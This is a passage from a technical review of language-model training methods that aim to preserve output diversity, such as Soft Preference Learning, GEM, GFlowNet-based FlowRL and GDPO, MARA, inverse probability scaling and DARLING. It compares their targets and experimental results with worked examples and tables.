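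SPL has a similar effect on whole answers. Its optimal policy is the optimal DPO policy with each answer's probability raised to the power β/α, then rescaled once across all answers. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a global temperature. This temperature is hard to apply when sampling from a finished model because the rescaling covers every possible answer, so SPL applies it during training.

The two kinds of temperature can give quite different results. Suppose a model gives two-word advice. Half the time it starts with "Tell", followed by either "her" (50%) or one of 50 words that make no sense there (1% each). The other half, it starts with "Ask", followed by "him" (52%) or "around" (48%).

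| Answer | Original | Token temperature 2 | Global temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask him | 26% | 25.5% | 10.1% |
| Tell her | 25% | 6.2% | 9.9% |
| Ask around | 24% | 24.5% | 9.7% |
| "Tell" and a senseless word (all 50 together) | 25% | 43.8% | 70.2% |

Token temperature pushes "Tell her" well below "Ask around", because 50 other words could also follow "Tell". Global temperature keeps the answers in their original order, which is the advantage that Slocum and colleagues stress. Each senseless answer therefore remains less likely than any sensible one, but there are so many that their combined share is higher than under token temperature. The claim that SPL produces better text than token temperature therefore depends on experiments.

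### Chat, mathematics and calibration

In the chat experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, on HH-RLHF with β at 0.1 and global temperatures from 1 to 11. For comparison, they sampled from the DPO model at different token temperatures, with and without three filters that remove unlikely tokens (top-k, top-p and min-p). Min-p, set here to 0.1, discards every token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely token.

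They measured quality in three ways:

- the win rate against an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical requests;
- the average score from a separate reward model;
- the cross-entropy with the reference model.

They also measured diversity in three ways, each across 16 answers per prompt: embedding distance, and logical disagreement and content diversity, both judged by GPT-4o-mini. Pairing each quality measure with each diversity measure gives nine comparisons. SPL had a better trade-off between quality and diversity than plain token temperature in all nine, and beat every filtered method in six. So a developer who already uses a good filter gains less from SPL than one who only raises the temperature.

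The sample outputs show how raising plain token temperature can fail. Asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model named the doctor Amelia in both printed examples. At a token temperature of 1.4, one of the two stories broke down into fragments of code. SPL at a global temperature of 2 produced two readable stories with different doctors, although one mentions a brother in the doctor's thoughts for no clear reason. The same setting also widened the range of positions on political statements.

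For mathematics, Slocum and colleagues trained a different version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a larger preference dataset. They sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 200 from MATH (competition problems), and counted a problem as solved if any solution was correct. They sorted the GSM8K problems by how many attempts another model needed, and classed those that took more than 64 as hard.

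| Solved within 128 attempts | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | SPL, global temperature 1.1 | SPL, global temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.75% | 54.07% | 58.34% | 43.07% |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.30% | 80.17% | 81.14% | 74.40% |
| GSM8K, easy | 98.80% | 98.51% | 98.38% | 98.22% |
| MATH, hard | 27.99% | 30.62% | 29.16% | 31.91% |
| MATH, medium | 69.07% | 62.66% | 62.01% | 66.96% |
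| MATH, easy | 92.77% | 94.49% | 92.63% | 86.05% |

SPL's best result is a gain of almost ten points on hard GSM8K problems, but a small increase in token temperature achieves more than half of that gain. The best global temperature also differs between the two datasets, and on GSM8K, raising it from 1.1 to 1.2 turns the gain into a loss. Ordinary DPO does best throughout on problems of medium difficulty. However, SPL tolerates higher temperatures better than token temperature scaling does. A token temperature of 1.2 reduced the score on hard GSM8K problems to 21.66%, about half of SPL's score at a global temperature of 1.2.

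Variety helps with hard problems because the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of success in one attempt. Raising p from 0.5% to 1% lifts the chance of solving a problem within 128 attempts from 47% to 72%. On an easy problem, a fall in p from 30% to 20% matters a great deal with a single attempt but hardly at all with 128, which will almost certainly include a correct solution either way. On easy GSM8K problems, SPL at 1.1 was right on the first attempt 24% of the time, compared with 34% for DPO.

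In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024) had split the KL penalty in the same way, but mainly to make answers less varied. They too trained Mistral-7B, and their best average scores on four benchmarks came from global temperatures of 0.9 and 0.95. Accuracy on GSM8K, for example, rose from 26.4% to 28.8%, although the margins of error were about two points. A global temperature of 1.2 raised entropy from 1.32 to 1.72 and increased the share of distinct word pairs. Both studies suggest that extra entropy tends to do harm when a user wants one correct answer.

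SPL's advantage in mathematics is less clear with min-p sampling. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p to both DPO and SPL, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard MATH problems. They explain that a token temperature just above 1 already gives enough variety for these problems, and min-p removes the few senseless tokens that this temperature produces. They expect SPL to have an advantage on still harder problems that need more variety, but did not test this.

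These temperatures are also far too low to produce proportional representation. With β at 0.1, a global temperature of 1.1 means α = 0.11, and in the 80/20 example the minority's answer would appear only about three times in a million. The mathematics results show that a slight increase in entropy can help a search for correct solutions, but they don't test whether a model can represent a population's disagreements and still give good answers.

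The third experiment tested calibration, meaning whether a model that puts 70% on an answer is right about 70% of the time. The researchers measured the probabilities each model gave to the letters A to D on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. The DPO model was more overconfident than the model it started from. Raising the global temperature reduced the calibration error and soon made calibration better than the starting model's. Temperatures slightly above 1 also improved accuracy.

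Each answer in this test is a single letter, so global and token temperature do nearly the same thing. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that token temperature works well on multiple-choice questions. The questions also have correct answers, and a model can learn to be less confident about facts without learning how people's views on euthanasia differ.

### Setting the entropy weight by theory

In SPL, the developer chooses α. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had instead looked for a weight that follows from the goal of matching annotators' preferences. Their target is the Plackett–Luce distribution, in which each answer's probability is exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all answers. They asked which penalty or bonus R(π), added to the reward, would make this distribution the optimum.

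The derivation is short. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain, so r + R(π) + πR′(π) has to be the same for every answer. In the target distribution, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant, and the solution is

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants C₁ and C₂ do not affect which policy is best. The average of −log π is the entropy, so the bonus must be the entropy with a weight of exactly 1. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching. The objective is the same as SPL's with α = 1 and β = 0, so no term pulls the policy towards the reference model.

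The proof assumes that the network can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one. Preference matching also needs a reward model that captures annotators' choices on the right scale. If the model makes every difference in reward twice as large as it should be, an entropy weight of 1 squares the annotators' odds, and an 80/20 split becomes 94/6. The theory has no parameter to tune, but in practice someone has to choose the scale of the reward. Xiao and colleagues divided the learned reward by 0.1, 0.5 or 1 before training, which has the same effect on the optimum as changing the entropy weight.

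Xiao and colleagues tried the plain version of the method on two models. With OPT-1.3B, a small open model, it produced unreadable text. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable each token is and is usually low for fluent text, was 2,343.56, against about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. With Llama-2-7B the difference was much smaller, at 7.15 against 5.48. They suggest that the number of possible answers caused the failure. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so nearly all the sequences it could write are meaningless, and the reward model never learned to score them. Even if each gets a low reward, together they can take most of the probability, as in the two-word example above. The same effect may explain part of SPL's loss of quality at high α, where the exponent β/α gives the reference model little influence.

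Their solution, conditional preference matching, reintroduces the reference model as a filter. Text that is probable enough under the reference model gets only the entropy bonus, and all other text gets the ordinary KL penalty. In theory, the policy then matches the annotators' preferences among the answers that pass the filter. The experiments used probability cut-offs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A whole answer of normal length almost never has a probability that high, so the researchers presumably applied the filter to single tokens, although their theorem is about whole answers.

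To test the result, they sampled two answers to each prompt and compared the policy's relative probabilities for the pair with the reward model's. The average divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, which they reported as improvements of 29% and 41%. When they divided Llama's reward by 0.1 instead of 1, the best improvement was 13%.

Llama matched the reward model better under conditional preference matching, but its answers did not become more varied. Entropy fell from 1.05 under the KL penalty to 0.79, even though the method is built around an entropy bonus. Average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, close to the maximum of 256, and this may explain some of the better match. A long answer has a much lower total probability than a short one, so two answers of different lengths usually have very unequal probabilities, which inflates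 the divergence. If nearly all answers run to the maximum length, that source of mismatch disappears. The test also compares the policy with a reward model, so it is not evidence that the policy's answers match the views of any group of people.

### Entropy in supervised fine-tuning

Olmo 3's Think model lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning. The usual loss at that stage is cross-entropy, −log f(y|x), where f is the model, y is the next token in the example answer, and x is the text before it. This loss falls only when the model gives that token more probability, which leaves less for the alternatives. If the example answer is "I like coffee", training makes "tea" less likely, even though "tea" is just as sensible.

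An entropy bonus can be added to this loss to encourage varied answers, but it can also produce nonsense, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. A small increase in the probability of a token with probability f changes entropy at a rate of −log f − 1, which grows without limit as f approaches zero. The bonus therefore gives the largest reward for raising the probabilities of the rarest tokens, most of which are senseless in context. The cross-entropy loss does little to counter this because it does not depend directly on the probabilities of tokens that are absent from the examples.

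The effect can be large because vocabularies are large. If a vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the entropy weight is 0.1, and the training data always has the same token at some place in the text, the optimum gives that token about 77% of the probability and spreads the other 23% evenly over the rest. A real network may never reach this optimum, but Li and colleagues saw movement in the same direction. When they trained a model with an entropy weight of 0.1, the best of three values they tried, its answer about Atlantis contained stray letters and pieces of code.

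SPL avoids this problem because its cross-entropy term averages over the policy's own answers rather than over training examples. It penalizes each answer according to how improbable it is under the reference model, so a senseless answer is penalized heavily. An equivalent penalty in supervised fine-tuning would require knowing how probable the model's answers are under the distribution that produced the training data, but the developer has only examples from it.

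Li and colleagues get round this with a method called GEM, short for game-theoretic entropy maximization. It introduces a second distribution, q, which controls how much each competing token loses. The loss for an example token y is

Σ q(y′) · [log f(y′) − log f(y)]

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The distribution q is proportional to f^(1/b), with b between 0 and 1, so it is a sharper version of the model's own distribution. No second network is necessary, and training costs about the same as usual. At b = 1 the method is ordinary cross-entropy training.

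Suppose the model gives four tokens probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the third is the one in the training example. Cross-entropy training raises the third token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) by 0.80 units and lowers the others by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. With b = 0.7, the value in the main experiments, GEM lowers them by about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.06, so the most likely token's logit falls further than under cross-entropy and the least likely token's falls less.

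GEM's upward push on the example token also weakens sooner. If that token already has 90% and ten others have 1% each, cross-entropy still pushes it up with a force of 0.10, compared with 0.016 for GEM. In the ideal case, GEM ends at the distribution of the training data with every probability raised to the power b. Tokens that never occur in the data would then stay at zero, whereas the simple entropy bonus gives them a positive probability.

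This ideal endpoint is the same as sampling from the data distribution at a token temperature of about 1.4. Li and colleagues contrast GEM with raising the temperature, so the contrast can only lie in how training proceeds from a pretrained model. Their measurements give some support to this, because the GEM model's weights stayed closer to those of the pretrained model.

After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on answers from UltraFeedback, the average entropy of its next token was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks that a computer can check, the model trained with GEM solved 82.5% of tasks within 100 attempts, compared with 75.5% for the one trained with cross-entropy. With a single attempt, they were nearly equal (32.6% and 32.7%). So the extra variety did not make individual answers worse in this case, although it did in SPL's mathematics tests.

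In chat, the researchers drew 32 answers to each question and used a reward model to select the best. The selected answers from the GEM-trained model won 50.4% of comparisons with GPT-4, and those from the cross-entropy model won 47.3%. The same reward model decided the winners, so this is weaker evidence than the programming result. GEM also preserved more of the model's existing knowledge, as average scores across six standard benchmarks fell by 0.3 points after training with GEM and by 1.5 points after training with cross-entropy.

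The gain in the content of answers is harder to judge. On a scale of 0 to 100, semantic diversity measured by embeddings was 14.2 for the pretrained model, 13.9 after cross-entropy training and 15.4 with GEM. By this measure, cross-entropy training removed very little variety, far less than supervised fine-tuning removed from Olmo 3's Think model. But the pretrained model's score may be too low, because it needed example answers in its prompt, which Li and colleagues note narrowed its output. Their training data also came from several models, whereas Think learned from two. These results therefore don't show how much variety GEM would preserve when a model learns from millions of answers by one or two teachers.

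## Sampling in proportion to reward

Ordinary preference training pushes a model toward the answers with the highest reward, and an entropy term only moderates that push. A model can instead be trained to give each answer with a probability proportional to its reward. The main tool for this is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which builds an object such as a sentence or a graph step by step and learns to sample finished objects with those probabilities.

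### Flow through partial answers

A language model chooses one token at a time, but the reward depends on the finished answer. To sample answers in proportion to their reward, the model would need to know, for each possible first token, the total reward of all the answers that start with it. A GFlowNet learns to approximate such totals. Its states are partial answers, starting with an empty one, and the flow through a state is the total reward of all the finished answers that can follow from it. Flow is an unnormalized probability. Dividing it by the flow of the empty answer gives the probability that the model passes through that state.

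Suppose the man with the dating-site problem can get one of three replies. "Tell her" and "Ask him" each earn a reward of 1, and "Ask around" earns 0.5. The flow is 1 through "Tell", 1.5 through "Ask", and 2.5 through the empty answer. The model should therefore start with "Tell" 40% of the time and "Ask" 60% of the time, and follow "Ask" with "him" two times out of three. The finished replies then appear 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, in proportion to their rewards.

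Real text has far too many continuations for anyone to add up their rewards. Training instead enforces a balance condition, which requires the flow entering each partial answer to equal the flow leaving it, and the flow ending in a finished answer to equal that answer's reward. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, used this idea to fine-tune language models. For two positions in a sampled text, their loss is

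( log[ R(sᵢ) · q(sᵢ→sⱼ) / q(stop|sᵢ) ] − log[ R(sⱼ) / q(stop|sⱼ) ] )²

Here sᵢ is the first i tokens of the text and sⱼ is the first j tokens, with j > i. R(s) is the reward the text would get if it ended at s, and q(stop|s) is the model's probability of ending it there. R(s) should equal the flow that stops at s, so dividing it by q(stop|s) gives the whole flow through s. The term q(sᵢ→sⱼ) is the product of the model's probabilities for the tokens between the two positions. The first logarithm is therefore the log of the flow the model sends from sᵢ to sⱼ, and the second is the log of the flow that sⱼ should receive. The full loss adds these squared differences over every pair of positions.

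For example, suppose "Tell her" earns a reward of 1 and the model stops there half the time, so the flow through it is 2. The other half of the time, the model adds "now" and stops, which sends a flow of 1 to "Tell her now". If the longer reply also earns 1, the loss is zero. If it earns only 0.5, the two sides differ by a factor of two, and training makes "now" less likely until the model adds it one time in three.

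A large enough network could bring this loss to zero on all texts at once, so the training texts don't have to come from the current model. Hu and colleagues mixed the model's latest samples with samples drawn at other temperatures and texts saved earlier in training. This lets the model keep learning from good answers it has stopped giving.

### Random numbers and sentences

Hu and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, for a random integer between 0 and 100, and it strongly favoured some numbers. They then trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, rewarding every valid number equally. The model learned to produce valid numbers, but the distribution stayed highly skewed, because any distribution over valid numbers earns the same expected reward. With GFlowNet training, the KL divergence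 between the model's distribution and the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to less than 0.0001.

This task is unusually easy because the right distribution is known. As Hu and colleagues point out, a developer could instead draw random numbers and train the model to imitate them. GFlowNets are more useful when a developer can score a text but has no samples from the desired distribution.

Sentence continuation is such a case. The aim is to sample whole continuations with probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the original model's probability for the continuation and T is below 1, so that fluent continuations become more common. T is a global temperature, as in Soft Preference Learning, but Hu and colleagues lower it instead of raising it. They fine-tuned a model to sample directly from this distribution, and report more varied samples as one of the method's advantages.

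They also trained a model to classify sentences as subjective or objective by sampling different chains of reasoning and combining the resulting answers. With only ten labelled examples, this method scored 10.9 percentage points higher than supervised fine-tuning.

### Learning from preference pairs

*GDPO* (Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim, 2024) applies GFlowNets to preference data without training a separate reward model. It uses the detailed balance version of the loss, which compares only neighbouring positions in an answer. The reward at each token combines the reference model's probability for that token with a bonus where the reference model is likely to stop. At the end of the answer, the reward also includes a term for whether annotators chose that answer over the alternative. *GDPO* treats each recorded choice as certain, so a narrow preference counts as much as a clear one.

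They fine-tuned two small models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-2.7B, on dialogue and summarization. They measured diversity by the distance between embeddings and used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the dataset's reference answers. The dialogue results were as follows:

| Method | Sampling temperature | Win rate (± standard error) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.0 | 51.8% ± 1.9 | 35.3 |
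| DPO | 1.2 | 46.7% ± 1.8 | 42.8 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 20.6% ± 13.2 | 50.8 |
| GDPO | 1.0 | 43.7% ± 9.0 | 69.0 |

GDPO nearly doubled DPO's diversity, and DPO did not come close at any tested temperature. The effect on quality is uncertain, because the eight-point drop in win rate is smaller than GDPO's standard error. GDPO did worse on summarization, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to summaries' need for consistency. Some of the added diversity in dialogue may come from off-topic answers.

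### The same optimum as an entropy bonus

Neither method requires sampling in proportion to the raw reward. A developer can choose any positive function of the reward, and Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, start from the exponential. Their target is

exp(β·r(x,y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities sum to one. In this formula β multiplies the reward, so a high β sharpens the distribution. The β of the KL penalty divides the reward and has the opposite effect.

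FlowRL trains the policy π to minimize its KL divergence from this target. Writing out the divergence gives

KL(π ‖ exp(βr)/Z) = Σ π log π − Σ π·(βr − log Z) = −H(π) − β·E[r] + log Z

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and E[r] is its average reward. Training cannot change log Z, because it depends only on the rewards. Minimizing the divergence is therefore the same as maximizing β·E[r] + H(π), or, after dividing by β,

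E[r] + H(π)/β

This is average reward plus an entropy bonus weighted by 1/β. With a perfect network and perfect training, FlowRL's basic target would produce the same model as an entropy bonus of that weight. At β = 1, the target is what Xiao and colleagues called preference matching.

The variety in the target depends on β. For three answers with rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5, β = 1 gives shares of about 38%, 38% and 23%. At β = 15, the value Zhu and colleagues use, the first two get almost exactly half each and the third gets less than 0.03%. Sampling in proportion to exp(15r) therefore preserves variety among answers with equal rewards but rarely produces an answer that scores somewhat lower.

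### FlowRL's training and results

Zhu and colleagues cannot compute Z(x), so they train a small three-layer network to predict it from the language model's internal representation of the prompt. The policy and this network together minimize a loss known as trajectory balance:

( log Z(x) + log π(y|x) − β·r(x,y) )²

This loss covers a whole answer at once and is zero when the policy matches the target. Zhu and colleagues show that, on average, its gradient moves the policy in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence.

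They made three changes before using it on long mathematical reasoning. First, they multiplied the target by π_ref(y|x), the reference model's probability for the answer. The target is then the solution of the standard KL-penalized objective with a penalty weight of 1/15 (about 0.067), so correct solutions that the reference model rarely produces stay rare.

Second, they rescaled the rewards within each group of sampled answers by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This can sharpen the target further. If the three answers with rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5 formed a group, the third answer's share would fall below one in a hundred billion.

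The third change is a length correction. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and with answers of up to 8,000 tokens, the updates became unstable. Zhu and colleagues therefore divided both log π and log π_ref by the answer's length. This also changes the target, because the loss is now zero when

log π(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + length · (β·r − log Z)

Suppose the reference model assigns 25% probability to a short correct answer, 25% to a correct answer twice as long, and 50% to wrong answers. Without the correction, the two correct answers would end up with about half each, but with it, the target is about 39% for the short one and 61% for the long one. The correction stabilizes training but also favours longer correct answers.

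The researchers trained Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on code. They compared FlowRL with PPO and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one by how far it scores above or below the group's average. Across six mathematics benchmarks, FlowRL improved average accuracy by 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO. It also beat both on three coding benchmarks and produced substantially more varied solutions, according to an analysis of the reasoning.

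The mathematics scores are averages over 16 attempts at each problem, so they measure how often the model is right, not how many different solutions it can find. Before the length correction, FlowRL's target belongs to the same family as the target in ordinary KL-penalized training, so its advantage over GRPO probably comes from its training method and settings. Researchers have since tried FlowRL on moral dilemmas, where an answer's score depends on someone's judgement and small differences in reward can remove a position from the model's answers.

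### A target that is already narrow

If a developer can choose the target, a narrow model may have learned a narrow target well. GX-Chen and colleagues argue this about the KL penalty. A weak penalty magnifies small reward gaps, and a penalty of any strength keeps rare good answers rare. Unlimited computing power and perfect training would not fix either problem. A weak entropy bonus on its own also magnifies reward gaps, but it makes equally good answers equally likely.

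Many researchers had instead blamed the type of KL divergence. The usual penalty is a reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own answers. They call it "mode seeking" because it can be low even when the policy covers only one group of good answers. A forward KL penalty averages over the reference model's answers, so on this view it should lead the policy to cover more of them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) still attributes collapse to reverse KL's mode-seeking behaviour. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the mode-seeking intuition comes from models too simple to represent the target. A flexible model can match a varied target under either divergence, so the shape of the target matters more.

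A forward KL penalty can also produce a concentrated target. Its solution is

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where β is again the penalty weight and Λ is a number, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the share outside the best answer is at most β·(1 − p)/Δ, where p is the best answer's probability under the reference model and Δ is its lead in reward over the next best. Lowering β far enough therefore concentrates the policy on one answer, but the lower answers decline much more slowly than under the usual penalty.

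GX-Chen and colleagues propose to correct the target by adjusting the rewards, a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a quality threshold and picks, from the answers that reach it, the one that is most likely under the reference model. This answer, z, is the anchor. Every answer above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

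The second term compensates exactly for an answer's lower probability under the reference model, so all answers above the threshold become equally likely. Answers below it keep their original rewards.

The three-answer version of the dating-site case shows the effect clearly, where the reference model assigns the answers probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. The first three rows use a penalty weight of 0.01.

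| Ideal result | Tell her now (reward 1.0) | Husband first (reward 0.9) | Say nothing (reward 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL penalty | 99.99% | 0.01% | practically 0% |
| Forward KL penalty | 94.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| MARA, threshold 0.8 | 50% | 50% | practically 0% |
| Proportional to raw reward | 41.7% | 37.5% | 20.8% |

With a threshold of 0.5, MARA would give each answer a third. The threshold the developer sets therefore determines which positions the model keeps. For tasks without a fixed scale of rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the sampled rewards. They report that MARA, without any separate measure of diversity, improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), keeps this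 conclusion and stresses that the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty together define the target.

### Dividing rewards by frequency

A competing explanation puts the cause in the way an update depends on what the model already does. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a model that picks one of several outcomes. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i and aᵢ its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. Training by small gradient steps on the outcomes' logits changes the ratio of two outcomes at the rate

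d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ

When two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the update reinforces the more common one more strongly, because it multiplies each advantage by the outcome's current probability. The more common outcome's next increase is then larger still. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post, also attributes the collapse to the update and proposes a rule that limits how much reinforcement an action can receive.

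Sinha and colleagues remove the multiplier by dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency, a method called inverse probability scaling. In a group of 16 answers, suppose 12 advise speaking to the husband first and 4 advise telling the sister, and all earn a reward of 1. After the division, each answer favoring the husband earns 1.33 and each answer favoring the sister earns 4, so both positions earn 16 in total. GRPO then compares each answer's reward with the group average of 2, which makes the common advice less likely and the rare advice more likely until they appear equally often. When rewards differ, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

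That result depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. In the dating-site case, adding 10 to every reward would change the shares from 41.7%, 37.5% and 20.8% to about 34%, 34% and 32%. The zero point of a reward model trained on comparisons is arbitrary. An exponential target avoids this problem because adding a constant to every reward leaves the shares unchanged.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a language-model benchmark made of puzzles in which many answers fit the evidence and a program can list them all. They measured what share of the valid answers each trained model found within the same number of samples.

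| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but the 43.9% comes from the best of 15 combinations of two settings, the group size and the lowest value a frequency can take. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, and all of them beat GRPO, the weakest by less than two points. In a separate test on molecules, the method found 7,371 different high-scoring candidates under one reward function, compared with 5,695 for an established method.

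FlowRL's low scores are surprising because it was designed to match a distribution. Sinha and colleagues also tried it on a grid with several equally high peaks of reward, and it settled on one of them, as GRPO did. FlowRL's ideal target would include all the peaks unless the reference model strongly favoured one, so the failure probably arose during training and not from the target itself. However, Sinha and colleagues developed a competing method, and their tasks differ from those FlowRL was built for.

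In an experiment closer to moral questions, Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy trained with GRPO soon reached the first destination nearly every time, even with an entropy bonus, while inverse probability scaling kept the two about equally common. Many different texts can reach the same verdict, just as many paths can reach the same destination. If every text earns the same reward, sampling in proportion to reward favors the verdict that can be written in more ways. Inverse probability scaling could correct this, but the developer would first need a program or a model to identify the verdict in each answer. Otherwise nearly every text is unique, so all frequencies are equal and dividing by them has no effect.

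Even then, the reasons might vary little. In the grid experiment, the model still reached both destinations but used only a few of the paths to each. A model trained this way on moral questions could give both verdicts about equally often while always using the same argument for a given verdict.

### Noise from sampling

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, attribute the problem to the difference between an ideal update and a real one. They show that when answers are either right or wrong, the ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the model becomes more accurate without changing its mix of correct answers.

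In practice, training estimates each update from a limited sample. Suppose a model gives each of two equally good answers half the time, but one happens to appear more often in the sample, and the update moves the split to 60–40 or 40–60. Each answer's expected probability is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. The next sample comes from the changed model, so these errors accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, random updates that average zero reduce expected entropy.

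They tested this by repeatedly training a model on its own answers with a reward of 1 for every answer. Entropy fell, although the reward favoured no answer over another. Entropy also fell over time when they gave every answer a reward of −1, even though this penalizes common answers more often and might be expected to increase variety. In ordinary reinforcement learning, methods that reduce the noise in each update slowed the loss of entropy. This fits their explanation but does not show how much of the loss is due to noise.

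Some loss of entropy is harmless. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, wrong answers were much more varied than correct ones, so a model that makes fewer mistakes becomes less varied overall even if its correct solutions stay the same. They therefore apply the KL penalty only to changes in the mix of correct answers, a method they call conditional KL regularization. For each correct answer, they calculate how much its log-probability has risen relative to the reference model, then subtract the average rise among all correct answers in the group. They penalize answers whose log-probability has risen more than this average.

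Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on competition mathematics for up to 20 passes through the data. Compared with an ordinary KL penalty, the conditional penalty preserved about as much variety among correct solutions and gave higher accuracy. Training without a penalty worked best on problems similar to the training set, but performance collapsed on Apex 2025, a much harder set. To use this method on moral questions, a developer would have to replace correctness with some standard for acceptable answers.

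### Where the three explanations conflict

GX-Chen et al., Sinha et al. and Huang et al. agree that better exploration alone will not prevent collapse, and all three groups change the training signal. They disagree most clearly about how training affects the relative probabilities of equally good answers. GX-Chen et al. find that perfect training with a KL penalty preserves the reference model's probability ratio between these answers, and Huang et al. reach the same result for each ideal update. Sinha et al. argue that the ratio grows even without noise, and that neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus removes the cause of this growth.

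Much of this conflict comes from different assumptions about how an update changes the probabilities. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another 10%, and wrong answers 50%. The ideal update of Huang and colleagues could raise the correct answers to 80% and 20%, which keeps their ratio at four to one. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits, as Sinha and colleagues assume, raises the first answer's logit by 0.20 and the second's by 0.05, so the ratio grows to about 4.6 to one. Both calculations use the same expected reward, which does not depend on how probability is divided between equally good answers. The growing ratio therefore comes from how gradient steps change the probabilities, not from the objective alone.

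Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they call collapse inevitable under any regularization, because their equation leaves out the terms that an entropy bonus or KL penalty adds. With an entropy bonus, the exact optimum gives equally rewarded outcomes equal probability. They also say the ratio grows exponentially, but the growth slows as the model approaches the maximum reward, because the advantages shrink towards zero. Their experiments still show that GRPO can collapse in practice with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

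The explanations apply to different situations. In mathematics, where every correct solution earns the same reward, uneven updates and sampling noise can narrow a model even when the ideal target is varied. On moral questions, a reward model will rarely score two positions exactly equally, and a small gap is enough to make the target itself narrow. Reducing noise would then only make the model reach that narrow target more reliably. To keep both positions, a developer would have to change the rewards for them, raise the entropy weight, or set a threshold above which both count as equally good.

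## Rewarding answers that differ from others in the same group

GRPO compares the rewards of the answers in a group. A developer can also compare the answers themselves and give extra reward to those that differ from the others. Unlike an entropy bonus, this requires a definition of "different", and that definition determines which kind of variety the model learns.

### How DARLING scores a group

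Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, call their version Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, or DARLING. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a trained classifier sorts them into groups with the same meaning. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it:

Div(yᵢ) = (number of other answers that differ from yᵢ) / (n − 1)

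where n is the number of answers sampled. The paper's example uses four jokes about programming. Two of them play on the double meaning of "bug", so the classifier treats them as equivalent, while the other two are unlike any of the rest. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the three other jokes and scores 2/3. The remaining two score 3/3.

DARLING then multiplies this score by the quality reward:

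r_DARLING(x,yᵢ) = r(x,yᵢ) × Norm(Div(yᵢ))

Norm keeps the diversity score between 0 and 1. GRPO uses the product in place of the ordinary reward, but no longer divides by the group's standard deviation.

Li and colleagues multiply the quality and diversity scores because the two have different scales, so one could dominate a sum. Multiplying also avoids tuning a weight for each. Standardizing both scores and adding them worked nearly as well. The model then won 53.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, versus 55.2% when the scores were multiplied.

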